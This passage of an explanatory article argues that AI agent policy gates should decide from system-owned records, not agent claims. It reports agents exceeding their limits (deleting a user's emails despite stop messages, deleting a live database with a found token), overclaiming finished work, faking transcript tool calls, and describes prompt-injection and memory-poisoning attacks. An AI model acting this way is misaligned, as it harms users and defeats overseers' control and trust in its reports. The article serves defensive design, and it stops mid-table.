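# Policy gates for AI agents that read system-owned state instead of the agent's claims

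## What a policy gate is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands or sending requests to other software. It can pay a refund, delete a file or publish a web page, and some of these actions are hard to undo. A policy gate is the component that every such action must pass before it takes effect. It compares the action with a written policy, then allows it, denies it, or holds it until someone with the authority to decide does so.

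Some gates decide only from system-owned state, meaning stored facts that only trusted components can write. Examples include approvals, spending totals and a halt flag, which blocks actions until an authorized person clears it. These gates do not treat agent claims as evidence. Agent claims are anything the agent writes or can alter, including its output, its memory and its summary of what it has done.

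Researchers have built policy gates under many names. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for checking high-risk actions at the point of execution, names seven earlier systems it builds on. They include AgentSpec, a language for writing constraints on agent behaviour; FORGE, whose rules take earlier actions into account; and Atomic Decision Boundaries, which ties the decision to the effect. They all place the check outside the model.

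### From model output to tool call

A language model only produces output. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer tells the model which operations exist and what arguments each one takes, and the model never runs them itself. Its output may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for one operation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which the request has an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. Ordinary application code reads those fields, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model, which then makes another call or gives a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop and includes issuing refunds for lost orders as one sample use.

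The gate belongs between the agent's call and its execution. The application passes the call to the gate and sends it on to the payment code only if the gate allows it. If the gate denies a refund, there is nothing to reverse, because the refund is still only a few fields of data.

An application can't check every tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the application receives the response. A gate inside the application's own loop would then run too late to block it. A developer who needs to check these actions beforehand can leave the server-run versions off and give the model tools that the application executes.

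### A refund of £80

In an invented shop, an agent answers customers and issues refunds under a daily limit of £1,000. The shop's system, not the agent, stores the day's refund total, managers' approvals and a halt flag. The agent proposes an £80 refund and says that a manager approved it and that today's total is £200.

The refund would bring the total to £280 by the agent's figures, well within the limit. The gate instead reads the records, which show no approval and a total of £960. The refund would bring that total to £1,040, so the gate denies it.

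The gate works without anyone knowing why the agent's account was wrong. The agent may have relied on its memory of the morning's total, or a customer may have planted the sentence about the manager. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate designed on the same principle. It treats the agent as untrusted, and its guarantees do not depend on distinguishing an attack from a model failure or from ordinary pursuit of the task.

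The gate does read the agent's proposal, which is consistent with not relying on the agent's claims. The £80 specifies what the payment service will do if the gate allows it, so a wrong amount is a different proposal, and the gate checks that one. The £200 is a claim about the world, and the shop has a better source for it.

Millstone and colleagues write down the inputs to a decision in a way that makes the split visible:

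$$\kappa = (A, a, o, x, h)$$

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *a* the action, *o* the resource it acts on, *x* the full set of arguments and *h* the trusted external state at the time of the decision. In the shop, *a* is "issue a refund", *o* is the order, *x* includes the £80, and *h* contains the total, the approvals and the halt flag. The agent's call supplies *a*, *o* and *x*. The platform supplies *A* and *h* through a channel the agent cannot write to. If the agent could choose *A*, it could pose as an agent with looser rules.

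### The reference monitor

The idea of a policy gate is half a century older than AI agents. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the systems on the market could not enforce those clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's findings on what a secure system would need. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run programs on the machine. A barrier around the machine would not stop such a user, so the check has to happen where programs access data.

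The report's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper proof. If a user can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
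- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson then assessed a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs depended on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the check, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into the system several times.

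An agent's gate can fail in the same way. Suppose the shop's gate checks every call to the refund tool, but the agent can also run commands on a machine that stores the payment key. The agent could then bypass the gate by sending a refund command straight to the payment service. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' tool calls, guards against tampering by moving the gate to a separate host, along with the policy, the users' keys and the secrets that tools need. The agent has no credentials to read or change any of them. The requirement that a gate be small favours rules like the shop's, which need only an addition and a comparison, over a second language model that evaluates the refund.

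Anderson stated explicitly that the concept assumes that the system always identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that nobody interferes with the communication lines, and that the hardware works.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which shape almost every policy gate. One is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, so the shop's gate must already be working when the agent restarts after a crash with a half-finished refund in its queue. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. If it saves the result of an earlier check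 to gain speed, it must update that result whenever the authority behind it changes. A gate that would have allowed the £80 refund in the morning, when the total was £200, cannot reuse that answer once the total is £960.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless the policy's conditions for permitting it are met. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, the system refuses it, somebody complains and the designer corrects the policy. If the policy instead lists what is forbidden, the system allows anything the designer forgot to list, and in normal use nobody may notice. Suppose the shop adds a tool that issues store credit but forgets to write a rule for it. The tool does not work on its first day if the gate denies by default, whereas a gate that only blocks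 listed actions lets the agent give away unlimited credit without causing an error.

By default, the gate in *aiAuthZ* denies any tool that the policy does not mention. Within a permitted tool, it also denies whatever the policy does not allow. For example, a user may have permission to fetch web pages, but the gate denies every fetch while the list of allowed addresses is empty. This stops the agent from sending data to an outside server through a web request.

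A gate that fails closed applies the same reasoning to breakdowns, denying the action when the check, its policy or its state is unavailable or unclear. If the shop's database does not respond, the gate denies the £80 refund even though the true total might be zero. This delays refunds for honest customers. Saltzer and Schroeder did not regard their principles as absolute rules, but they treated a violation as a sign of possible trouble that calls for a careful review of that part of the design.

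### What the gate trusts

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the system's guarantee. These components are called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. Millstone and colleagues include in theirs the platform that identifies the agent, the proxy that enforces the policy, the connector that translates a tool call into terms the policy can use, the person who writes the policy for the data source, and the backend that executes the call. They exclude the model, its prompt, the text that tools return, and the arguments that the agent writes.

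For the shop, the trusted computing base includes the gate's code, the records it reads, every program allowed to write to those records, and the payment service. The £1,000 limit holds even if the agent is wrong about everything. But if a manager types £10,000 into the policy by mistake, the gate will enforce that limit instead.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model stays outside the trusted computing base partly because strangers can write to it. Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Millstone and colleagues describe the indirect form, in which the text arrives inside retrieved data, as a collapse of the distinction between data and instruction. The model receives a customer's complaint and the shop's instructions as text through the same channel, and a complaint can contain the sentence "A manager has approved this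 refund."

Such a sentence is dangerous because its reader has authority. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* takes the term from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to overwrite that file because the compiler had the licence.

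Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's mixing of two authorities. It acted for the operators when it recorded statistics and for the user when it wrote debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using. A shop's agent is in a similar position because it holds the shop's power to refund and takes requests from customers. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the software-security company Semgrep expects agents to create more such deputies at superhuman rates.

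The operating system in the story did perform a check. It confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory, which was true but irrelevant. A gate that confirmed only that the agent may issue refunds would make the same mistake. The shop's gate avoids this by checking for grounds that the customer cannot supply.

Hardy proposed a different remedy: capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both name an object and grant the right to use it. The compiler would then have written its debugging output with a token from the user, and a user without a token for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it. He distrusted ever-longer rules. At Tymshare, the condition for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Gate policies can grow in the same way. One piece of advice from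 OpenAI partly resembles Hardy's remedy, although OpenAI presents it as a way to reduce the model's work. Where the application already knows the order number, its code should supply it, and the refund tool should have no order number argument for the model to fill in. Injected text then cannot direct the refund to somebody else's order.

### A prompt rule, a credential and a gate

People often describe an agent as "not allowed" to do something, and the phrase hides which of three mechanisms is at work.

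A rule in the prompt is a sentence among the model's instructions, such as "never let refunds exceed £1,000 in a day". In the example, the rule fails even if the model obeys it, because the model is working from a total of £200 and the refund appears to comply. An injected instruction can also override the rule. Millstone and colleagues object that a prompt relies on the same reasoner that interprets untrusted data to enforce its own limits. They add that in evaluations of tool use, a model's refusal in text does not reliably predict whether it will take the forbidden action.

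A credential's permissions are attached to the key or token that a service accepts. A payment service checks that the key may issue refunds, but the key is still valid for a refund that exceeds the daily limit. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent assigned to summarize issues from one engineering project, whose credential can read many projects. The service accepts reads from any of them. Standards such as OAuth can narrow a token, which helps if the authorization service has a record of the agent's assignment and every backend enforces the restriction. But a token cannot contain an up-to-date daily total, because the total changes with each refund after the token is issued.

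A gate decides whether to allow each action when the agent proposes it, based on the action's arguments and the state at that moment. This makes it suitable for rules about hours, approvals and running totals. Running totals require the most from the surrounding system, because someone has to keep a trustworthy, ordered history of what has happened. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evaluation does not cover cumulative limits like the shop's.

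A sensible design uses all three. The prompt tells the agent about the limit, so it proposes fewer refunds that the gate will deny. The credential caps what any allowed call can do. It has to stay behind the gate, because an agent that holds it can call the payment service directly. None of the three restricts what the agent tells the customer, so after the denial it can still write that the £80 is on its way.

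## Why an agent's own account cannot carry a safety check

Suppose that, instead of using a gate, the shop asked the agent before each refund whether the refund complied with the rules. The agent would clear the £80 refund, because it would rely on the same false total and supposed approval that led it to propose the refund.

Developers usually build a check like this by accident, when the only copy of a rule is in the agent's prompt or when code trusts a field that the agent fills in. It also happens when the agent acts on its own earlier notes, or when the system relies on the agent's report of what it has already done.

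### One cause behind the action and the check

Some invented numbers show how much a shared cause matters. Of 10,000 proposed actions, let 100 be bad, which is 1%. The self-check misses 90% of those because the same cause misleads it, so 90 bad actions take effect, or 0.9% of the total. A separate check that misses only 1% of the bad actions lets one through, or 0.01%. The calculation is the same for both:

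$$P(\text{bad and allowed}) = P(\text{bad}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{bad})$$

The last factor is the miss rate among bad actions, which a good overall score can hide. If the self-check passes all 9,900 good actions and catches 10 of the 100 bad ones, it is right 99.1% of the time but misses 90% of the bad actions. A shop that tested it on a normal day's traffic would probably conclude that it works well.

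The 90% applies only when the agent is wrong about the facts. An agent that makes a slip, such as typing £800 instead of £80, may well notice it on a second look, since nothing in its notes supports the larger figure. The 1% applies only when the separate check gets its facts from a different source. If the agent fills a database column with its own running total and the check reads that column, both can again be wrong for the same reason. The same can happen when the check is a second model that reads the same conversation.

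### A rule in the prompt

A model can follow a rule only if the rule is in the text it receives when it chooses an action. That text, the context, has a maximum length. When a long session approaches the limit, the software around the model drops older messages or replaces them with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails without asking. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes a screenshot in which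 the agent proposes to trash everything older than 15 February that is not on its keep list. The software developer Simon Willison describes screenshots in which, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 in the evening, Yue tells the agent to stop and its commands continue (Willison, 2026). She stopped the agent by running to the computer and killing the processes.

Yue said that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She was not sure that this was the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the compaction explanation to her.

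The agent gave a different account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. But her question had just restated the instruction, so the reply is weak evidence of what was in the context an hour earlier. The agent added that it had now saved the rule in its memory file, which is another place the agent can edit. Yue's stop messages had a similar weakness, because they were also text for the agent to interpret. A gate that read a halt flag would have blocked the next deletion however the agent interpreted her messages.

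*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured what happens to rules when software shortens a context. A rule can disappear or become weaker, as when "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate". A rule can also keep its wording but apply to the wrong object.

The experiment used recorded runs from two agent frameworks. It took 1,672 points at which an AutoGen agent called its model during customer-service tasks, and 324 actions by OpenHands agents working on software. Santos-Grueiro replayed these histories with a rule either in a protected part of the context or in an ordinary early message, and varied the pressure on space:

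$$\rho = \frac{\text{length of the material competing for space}}{\text{space available for that material}}$$

The material no longer fits when $\rho$ is above 1. The percentages below are the share of replays in which the rule reached the model intact.

| How the software limits the context | Where the rule was | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, fixed token limit | protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
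| AutoGen, fixed token limit | ordinary message | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps the beginning and end | ordinary message | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, drops older messages | ordinary message | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, summarizes older messages | ordinary message | 100% | 0% | 0% |

No attacker is needed for any of these losses. Ordinary logs and messages take up the space.

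The replays do not show how often this happens in practice. In the original recordings, $\rho$ never rose above 0.113, so the software never had to drop anything. An agent that loses a rule also does not necessarily break it. In a further test by Santos-Grueiro, with 90 runs across five models, the software removed or damaged the rule in all 20 runs designed to make it do so, but no model proposed a forbidden action in any of the 90. The tool descriptions still contained hints about the policy, which may have helped the models comply.

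Developers can at least detect the loss. In 25 of 48 test cases, software that copied the applicable rules into the context as best it could went ahead with an incomplete set. When it first checked that the whole set fitted, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. Santos-Grueiro recommends combining this check with a deterministic check on the proposed action, because a model can still propose something forbidden when the rule is in its context.

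PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, appears to have had that experience on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a live database volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion also removed the backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered.

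When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it replied, in a passage Futurism quotes, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not verified this. If that is true, a self-check would also have failed, because the agent would have relied on the same guess and answered that the command was safe for the live database. But this explanation is also the agent's own claim, and Live Science warns against reading it as a real understanding of what went wrong.

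The wording of the rule may also have mattered. According to the accountancy body ICAEW, the rule the agent cited forbids destructive "git commands", which are commands to a version-control tool. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. A gate that blocked only the listed git commands would also have allowed this deletion. A gate that required a stored approval before anyone deleted a volume would have blocked it, because there was no such approval, as long as the agent could not reach Railway without passing the gate.

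Prompt rules can go out of date, besides being open to injected instructions. If the owner lowers the refund limit at noon, an agent that started work at nine may still have the old limit in its context.

### A field that says "approved: true"

Some developers recognize the weakness of prompt rules and add a field called "approved" to the refund tool, with code that refuses the call unless the field is true. The code always runs, but the model writes the field's value along with the rest of the call, so the code checks only the agent's claim that the refund was approved.

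Every mistake about the approval now ends up in that field. The agent may mistake a manager's "I'm fine with refunds like this one" for an approval. A summary may have shortened "approve if the goods come back" to "approved". The customer may have planted the sentence that the agent read as an approval. The manager may also have approved the refund and since changed her mind, which is a problem even for gates that read real records.

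*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines a very similar field in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. When an agent finishes a task, it writes "success" or "fail" to a supervisor's database, and separate tests then check whether the apps are in the right state. Among 1,879 runs that failed those tests and in which the agent had reported a status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

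These runs used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the exact rate may not hold for current ones. Advani also excluded from the figure two agent designs that wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, because a status that never changes cannot count as a self-assessment. A check that relied on the status field in either design would never have failed a run.

Storing the status in a database, outside the model and its context, did not make it more accurate, because the agent was still its only author. A gate doesn't need the status field. It can take the order number from the call and look for an approval that a manager entered for that order. The agent may also supply the approval's reference number, since the gate uses it only to find the record. If the agent invents the number, the gate finds no approval and denies the refund.

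### A memory from an earlier session

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that they do not have to relearn a customer's history each time. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through memory, describes the cycle with two equations, given here with R for retrieval:

$$c_t = R(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before each session, the system uses the request to retrieve relevant notes from the memory saved from earlier sessions. After the session, it adds material to that memory from the session's full record, including tool results. One false sentence in a tool result on Monday can therefore come back on Friday as one of the agent's own notes. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* changes only that tool result, not the prompt, the requests or the memory software. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also points to the danger that hostile content can persist after the context it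 arrived in is gone.

On Friday, the model is unlikely to work out where the sentence came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) attributes this partly to the weak separation between instructions and data that makes prompt injection possible. A model also cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from when several sources share a context. "A manager approved refunds for this customer" reads the same whether the manager, the customer or the agent wrote it.

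In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage one false note can do. They built a simulated benefits office with LangChain, a widely used agent framework. The agent had to approve a claim if the applicant's income was below $40,000 and the household had more than two members. Each run contained 40 claims. At the eleventh claim, the researchers wrote a fake policy note into the agent's memory with an instruction to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000.

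Qwen-2.5 3B, a small model, decided 91% of the claims correctly without the note and 56% with it. It wrongly denied every eligible Region B applicant who came after the note, which brought the region's wrongful denial rate to 88.9%. Two larger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, made no mistakes on clean claims, but they also denied every eligible applicant the note targeted. Better reasoning did not help them because they treated the note as a fact.

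In a second version, the rule had five conditions, including a dependent child and two years of residence. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90%, even though wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%.

Hossain and colleagues then added a filter that searched new memories for suspicious patterns before saving them. With the filter on, the note had no effect on four of the five models they tested, but the fifth, GPT-4o-mini, still got 16.7% of the targeted decisions wrong. They acknowledge that an attacker could reword the note to get past the patterns. They ran all their tests in simulation and on one framework. They also audited LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK and found that none of them checked what went into memory.

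They also tested a policy gate, but against a different attack, in which the agent made forbidden tool calls such as attempts to read files outside a permitted folder. The gate blocked all 100 calls, and without it all 100 succeeded. That gate checked tool names and file paths, so a wrongful denial would have passed it. To catch one, a gate would have to read the applicant's income and household size from the office's records and apply the eligibility rule itself.

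Filters on memory have more serious problems than rewording. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model summarizes toxic text, the summary can look clean to a detector and still influence later output. Cleaning the text before the model summarized it helped a good deal, but cleaning only the summary could leave the influence in place. *MemPoison* (2026) covers notes that look harmless individually, so a filter that checks each one as it arrives finds nothing wrong. These notes do damage only when the agent retrieves them together or a later event triggers them.

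Memory can also go wrong without an attacker, when a model saves something it made up and later sessions build on it. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) tries to prevent this by testing whether the model answers consistently before it saves a fact. On real conversations, this reduced contamination by 20% to 62%, depending on the model. But a model can be consistently wrong, and the paper says that consistency cannot replace checking against an authoritative source.

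Other notes were true when the agent wrote them but have since become false. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes summaries that override fresh evidence months later because the system retrieves them more readily. If the agent noted in May that a customer was entitled to refunds without a receipt, it can still grant refunds based on that note in October, long after the shop dropped the offer.

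### A report of what the agent has done

Some rules depend on past events. To enforce a daily refund limit, a gate has to add up that day's earlier refunds, and to enforce a rule like "run the tests before you release the software", it has to check whether anyone ran the tests. The easiest way to get this information is to ask the agent.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how accurately agents describe their own work. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context, so no model had to skip any for lack of space. They used the tool calls to work out which files an agent had opened, and counted a whole file as read even if the agent had seen only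 one line unique to it.

In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file unread. What it then told the user varied:

- In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), it claimed a complete review.
- In 213 (27.5%), it did not mention the gap.
- In 152 (19.6%), it admitted the gap.

Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were no more honest about unfinished work. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects planted in each job, 58.2% compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

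There were only five jobs, all deliberately demanding, so these rates do not apply to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues also developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. A model classified the claims, omissions and admissions, but the count of unread files came directly from the transcripts. None of this required judging whether the agents meant to deceive.

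Developers report the same behaviour in their system cards, the documents released with a model that describe how it behaved in tests. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic.

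Training may be part of the cause. If a grader sees only a convincing final report, training rewards the report whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test the explanation.

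Customer service agents make false claims about refunds too. Advani examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which a separate program checked the final state of the database. In 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, the agent ended by claiming an action that had not happened, such as a refund to the customer's card. Most conversations succeeded, so these false claims made up about 6% of the total. But a shop that added up its refunds from such messages would count money it never paid out.

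In the telecom tasks, by contrast, the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently, and only 3% of failures ended with a false claim. This fits the case for separate checks, although Advani notes that one such environment is not enough to establish the cause.

Agents can also be wrong about what is still possible. After an agent from the software company Replit destroyed a user's database in July 2025, it told him that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried.

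Checking the full transcript instead of the agent's summary helps only if the agent can't alter the transcript. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

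### Claims may tighten a restriction, never loosen one

Self-reports do carry some information. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group. An agent's admission that it did not finish is therefore useful, but the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that it did. Of the 988 runs that the researchers did not class as admissions, 622 (63%) were incomplete, only slightly below the 67.9% for all runs.

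A gate can use the informative reports without depending on the others. It lets a claim tighten a restriction but never loosen one. Put the possible decisions in order, with deny lowest, then hold, then allow. The gate works out one decision from the records and another from the agent's claims, with allow as the default when the claims raise no concern. It then takes the lower of the two:

$$d = \min(d_{\text{records}},\ d_{\text{claims}})$$

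Nothing the agent writes can make the gate's decision more permissive than the records alone would support. Even an attacker who controls all of the agent's output can't get a refund through the gate if the records rule it out.

In the invented example from earlier, the self-check misses 90% of bad actions and the separate check misses 1%. If both must approve an action before it goes ahead, 0.9 of the 100 bad actions get through on average, assuming for simplicity that the checks' misses are independent. If either can approve it alone, about 90 get through, so the separate check adds almost no protection.

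In the shop, the gate holds a refund for a manager if the agent reports that the customer's story looks suspicious. If the agent reports a refund that is missing from the day's total, the gate can hold further refunds while someone investigates. But if the agent says that an earlier £80 refund failed and the total should come down, the gate keeps the total at £960 until the payment service confirms the failure. The agent also can't lift a hold that its own report caused, because that would loosen a restriction on the agent's word.

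Santos-Grueiro makes the same distinction for rules that software has summarized. A summary that permits something the original forbade is a security failure, while one that forbids too much reduces usefulness or availability. Ding and colleagues want an agent's stored state to preserve five properties, including two related ones, authority monotonicity and scope non-expansion.

An attacker can exploit this loss of availability. A customer who can't get a refund by injecting text may still be able to make the agent raise false alarms and delay other people's refunds. The shop can limit how many holds one conversation may cause, but a rule of this kind will always trade some convenience for safety.

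The tighten-only rule restricts what the agent may do, including denying claims. The fake note in the benefits office harmed applicants by making the agent deny their claims, even though denials can look like caution. A gate in that office would have to check denials against the applicant's records, just as it checks approvals.

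## The state a gate reads and who may write it

If an agent's claims can only make a decision stricter, the gate needs other records to justify an "allow". In the shop, these are the refund total, the approvals and the halt flag. The gate is only as reliable as these records, so its builder has to decide which facts it reads and who can change each of them.

### Four inputs and an independence test

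A gate's decision is a function of four inputs:

$$d = G(A, a, x, h)$$

The symbols for the agent's identity, the action, its arguments *x* and the system-owned state *h* come from Millstone and colleagues. Here *x* also includes the order or account that the action affects, and *h* includes the time of day because rules about opening hours and expiry depend on it.

The function leaves out everything else that surrounds a request, such as the prompt, the conversation, the agent's memory and any explanation the agent sends along. Call all of that *c*, and let *g* be the gate as somebody actually built it, which might read *c* as well. The gate is independent of the agent's account if *c* never makes a difference:

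$$g(A, a, x, h, c) = g(A, a, x, h, c') \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } c'$$

Two requests that agree on the four inputs must get the same verdict. A developer can test this by replaying a recorded request against a frozen copy of the state and changing the surrounding text. If the verdict changes, something other than the four inputs affects the gate. Even a thousand unchanged verdicts can't rule this out, so it is safer to build the gate so that the text never reaches it.

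A gate fails this test if it holds a refund because the agent reported a suspicious customer, since the agent's report changed the decision from "allow" to "hold". The test is meant for $d_{\text{records}}$, the part of the decision that can permit something.

The test shows only that nothing outside the four inputs affects the gate's decision, so a gate can pass and still rely on the agent's claims. A gate that reads the "approved: true" field passes because the agent's field is part of *x*. A gate that reads a total kept by the agent also passes, because the total is part of *h*.

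### A gate whose state changes

The function above describes a single decision, but a daily limit needs state that changes with every refund. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a monitor with an initial state $\mu_0$, a decision function and an update function.

$$\text{decide}(\mu, t, x) = (r, \mu') \qquad\qquad \text{next}(\mu, \ell) = \mu'$$

The decision function takes the current state, a tool *t* and its arguments. It returns a new state and a response *r*, either "allowed" or "denied". The update function changes the state after other events $\ell$, for example when the agent reads an email. Neither function takes the agent's identity as an input, because Dongol models one agent at a time.

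In the shop, the state is the day's refund total, which starts at zero. When the total is £960 and the agent proposes an £80 refund, the decision function returns "denied" and leaves the total unchanged. If the agent then proposes £40, the function returns "allowed" and a total of £1,000. At midnight, a signal from the shop's clock resets the total through the update function. The agent influences the total only by making refunds that the gate has allowed.

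Dongol's own example is a monitor whose state is the set of tools the agent may currently use. Trusted input can add tools, and its content can determine which ones. When the agent reads something untrusted, the monitor follows the tighten-only rule and removes a fixed set of tools, regardless of the content. The monitor also decides whether to allow a read based only on the source, so an email's content can't affect whether the agent may read it.

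Suppose an agent that knows the user's account number has to summarize an email, and the email tells it to fetch a web address containing that number. If the monitor removes the web tool when the agent reads the email, it denies the fetch. Dongol proved a general version of this with Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. If the monitor responds to the first read of untrusted data by permanently removing every tool an injection could call, the injection can reveal only what the same plan could have revealed without it.

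The proof covers an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The plan must also exist before the agent reads anything untrusted, so the proof excludes agents that choose each call as they go. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before giving up its sending tool, an injected message can go out before the tool is gone.

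The shop could not use such a rule for refunds, because its agent has to read a customer's complaint before refunding anything. The shop needs some trusted fact, such as an approval, that permits a refund after the agent has read untrusted text.

### A claim in a database is still a claim

Suppose the developers give the agent a tool called "record approval", which adds a row to the approvals table. The row has a timestamp and a unique number, and the shop backs it up every night. The gate would read the row as part of *h*, but it is still an agent claim because only the agent writes it, as with the status field in AppWorld. An agent's memory likewise remains an agent claim when a developer moves it from a text file to a database.

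Business computing ran into this problem long before agents did. When most work on computer security dealt with keeping secrets, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that a business's main concern is the integrity of its data. Their model divides data into two classes. Constrained data items are the records the business must keep valid, such as account balances. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including whatever a user types.

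Users can change constrained data only by running transformation procedures, which are programs certified to take the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Each procedure must also log enough for someone to reconstruct what it did.

One of the model's rules requires any procedure that takes unconstrained data from outside to behave correctly for every possible value, either by turning the input into valid data or by rejecting it. The "record approval" tool cannot meet this rule because the agent can write the same text whether or not a manager approved anything, and checking the text cannot establish the approval. A procedure that takes its input from the manager's own login can meet the rule. The shop can still store the agent's version, provided the gate never treats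 that field as an approval.

A developer can list every program that can write to each field the gate reads, then find out where those programs get their values. If a value can get from the agent's text into the field without being checked against another source, the field is an agent claim. The developer also needs to check whether outsiders can write to the field or its sources. Dongol assumes that attackers cannot write to the sources of trusted input, and gives the example of a calendar that fails this condition because it accepts invitations from outsiders.

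Clark and Wilson also call for procedures that verify the constrained data. *Commercial Security* explains that their model treats business data as a representation of something real, so people can count the stock and compare the money with the books. The shop can compare its refund total with the payment service's ledger every night, which would catch a refund made outside the gate or a fault in the program that keeps the total.

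### Who owns each kind of state

The owner answers for what a record means, and the writer is the program or person that can change it. In the shop, the arrangement might look like this:

| State | Owner | Permitted writer | Event that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
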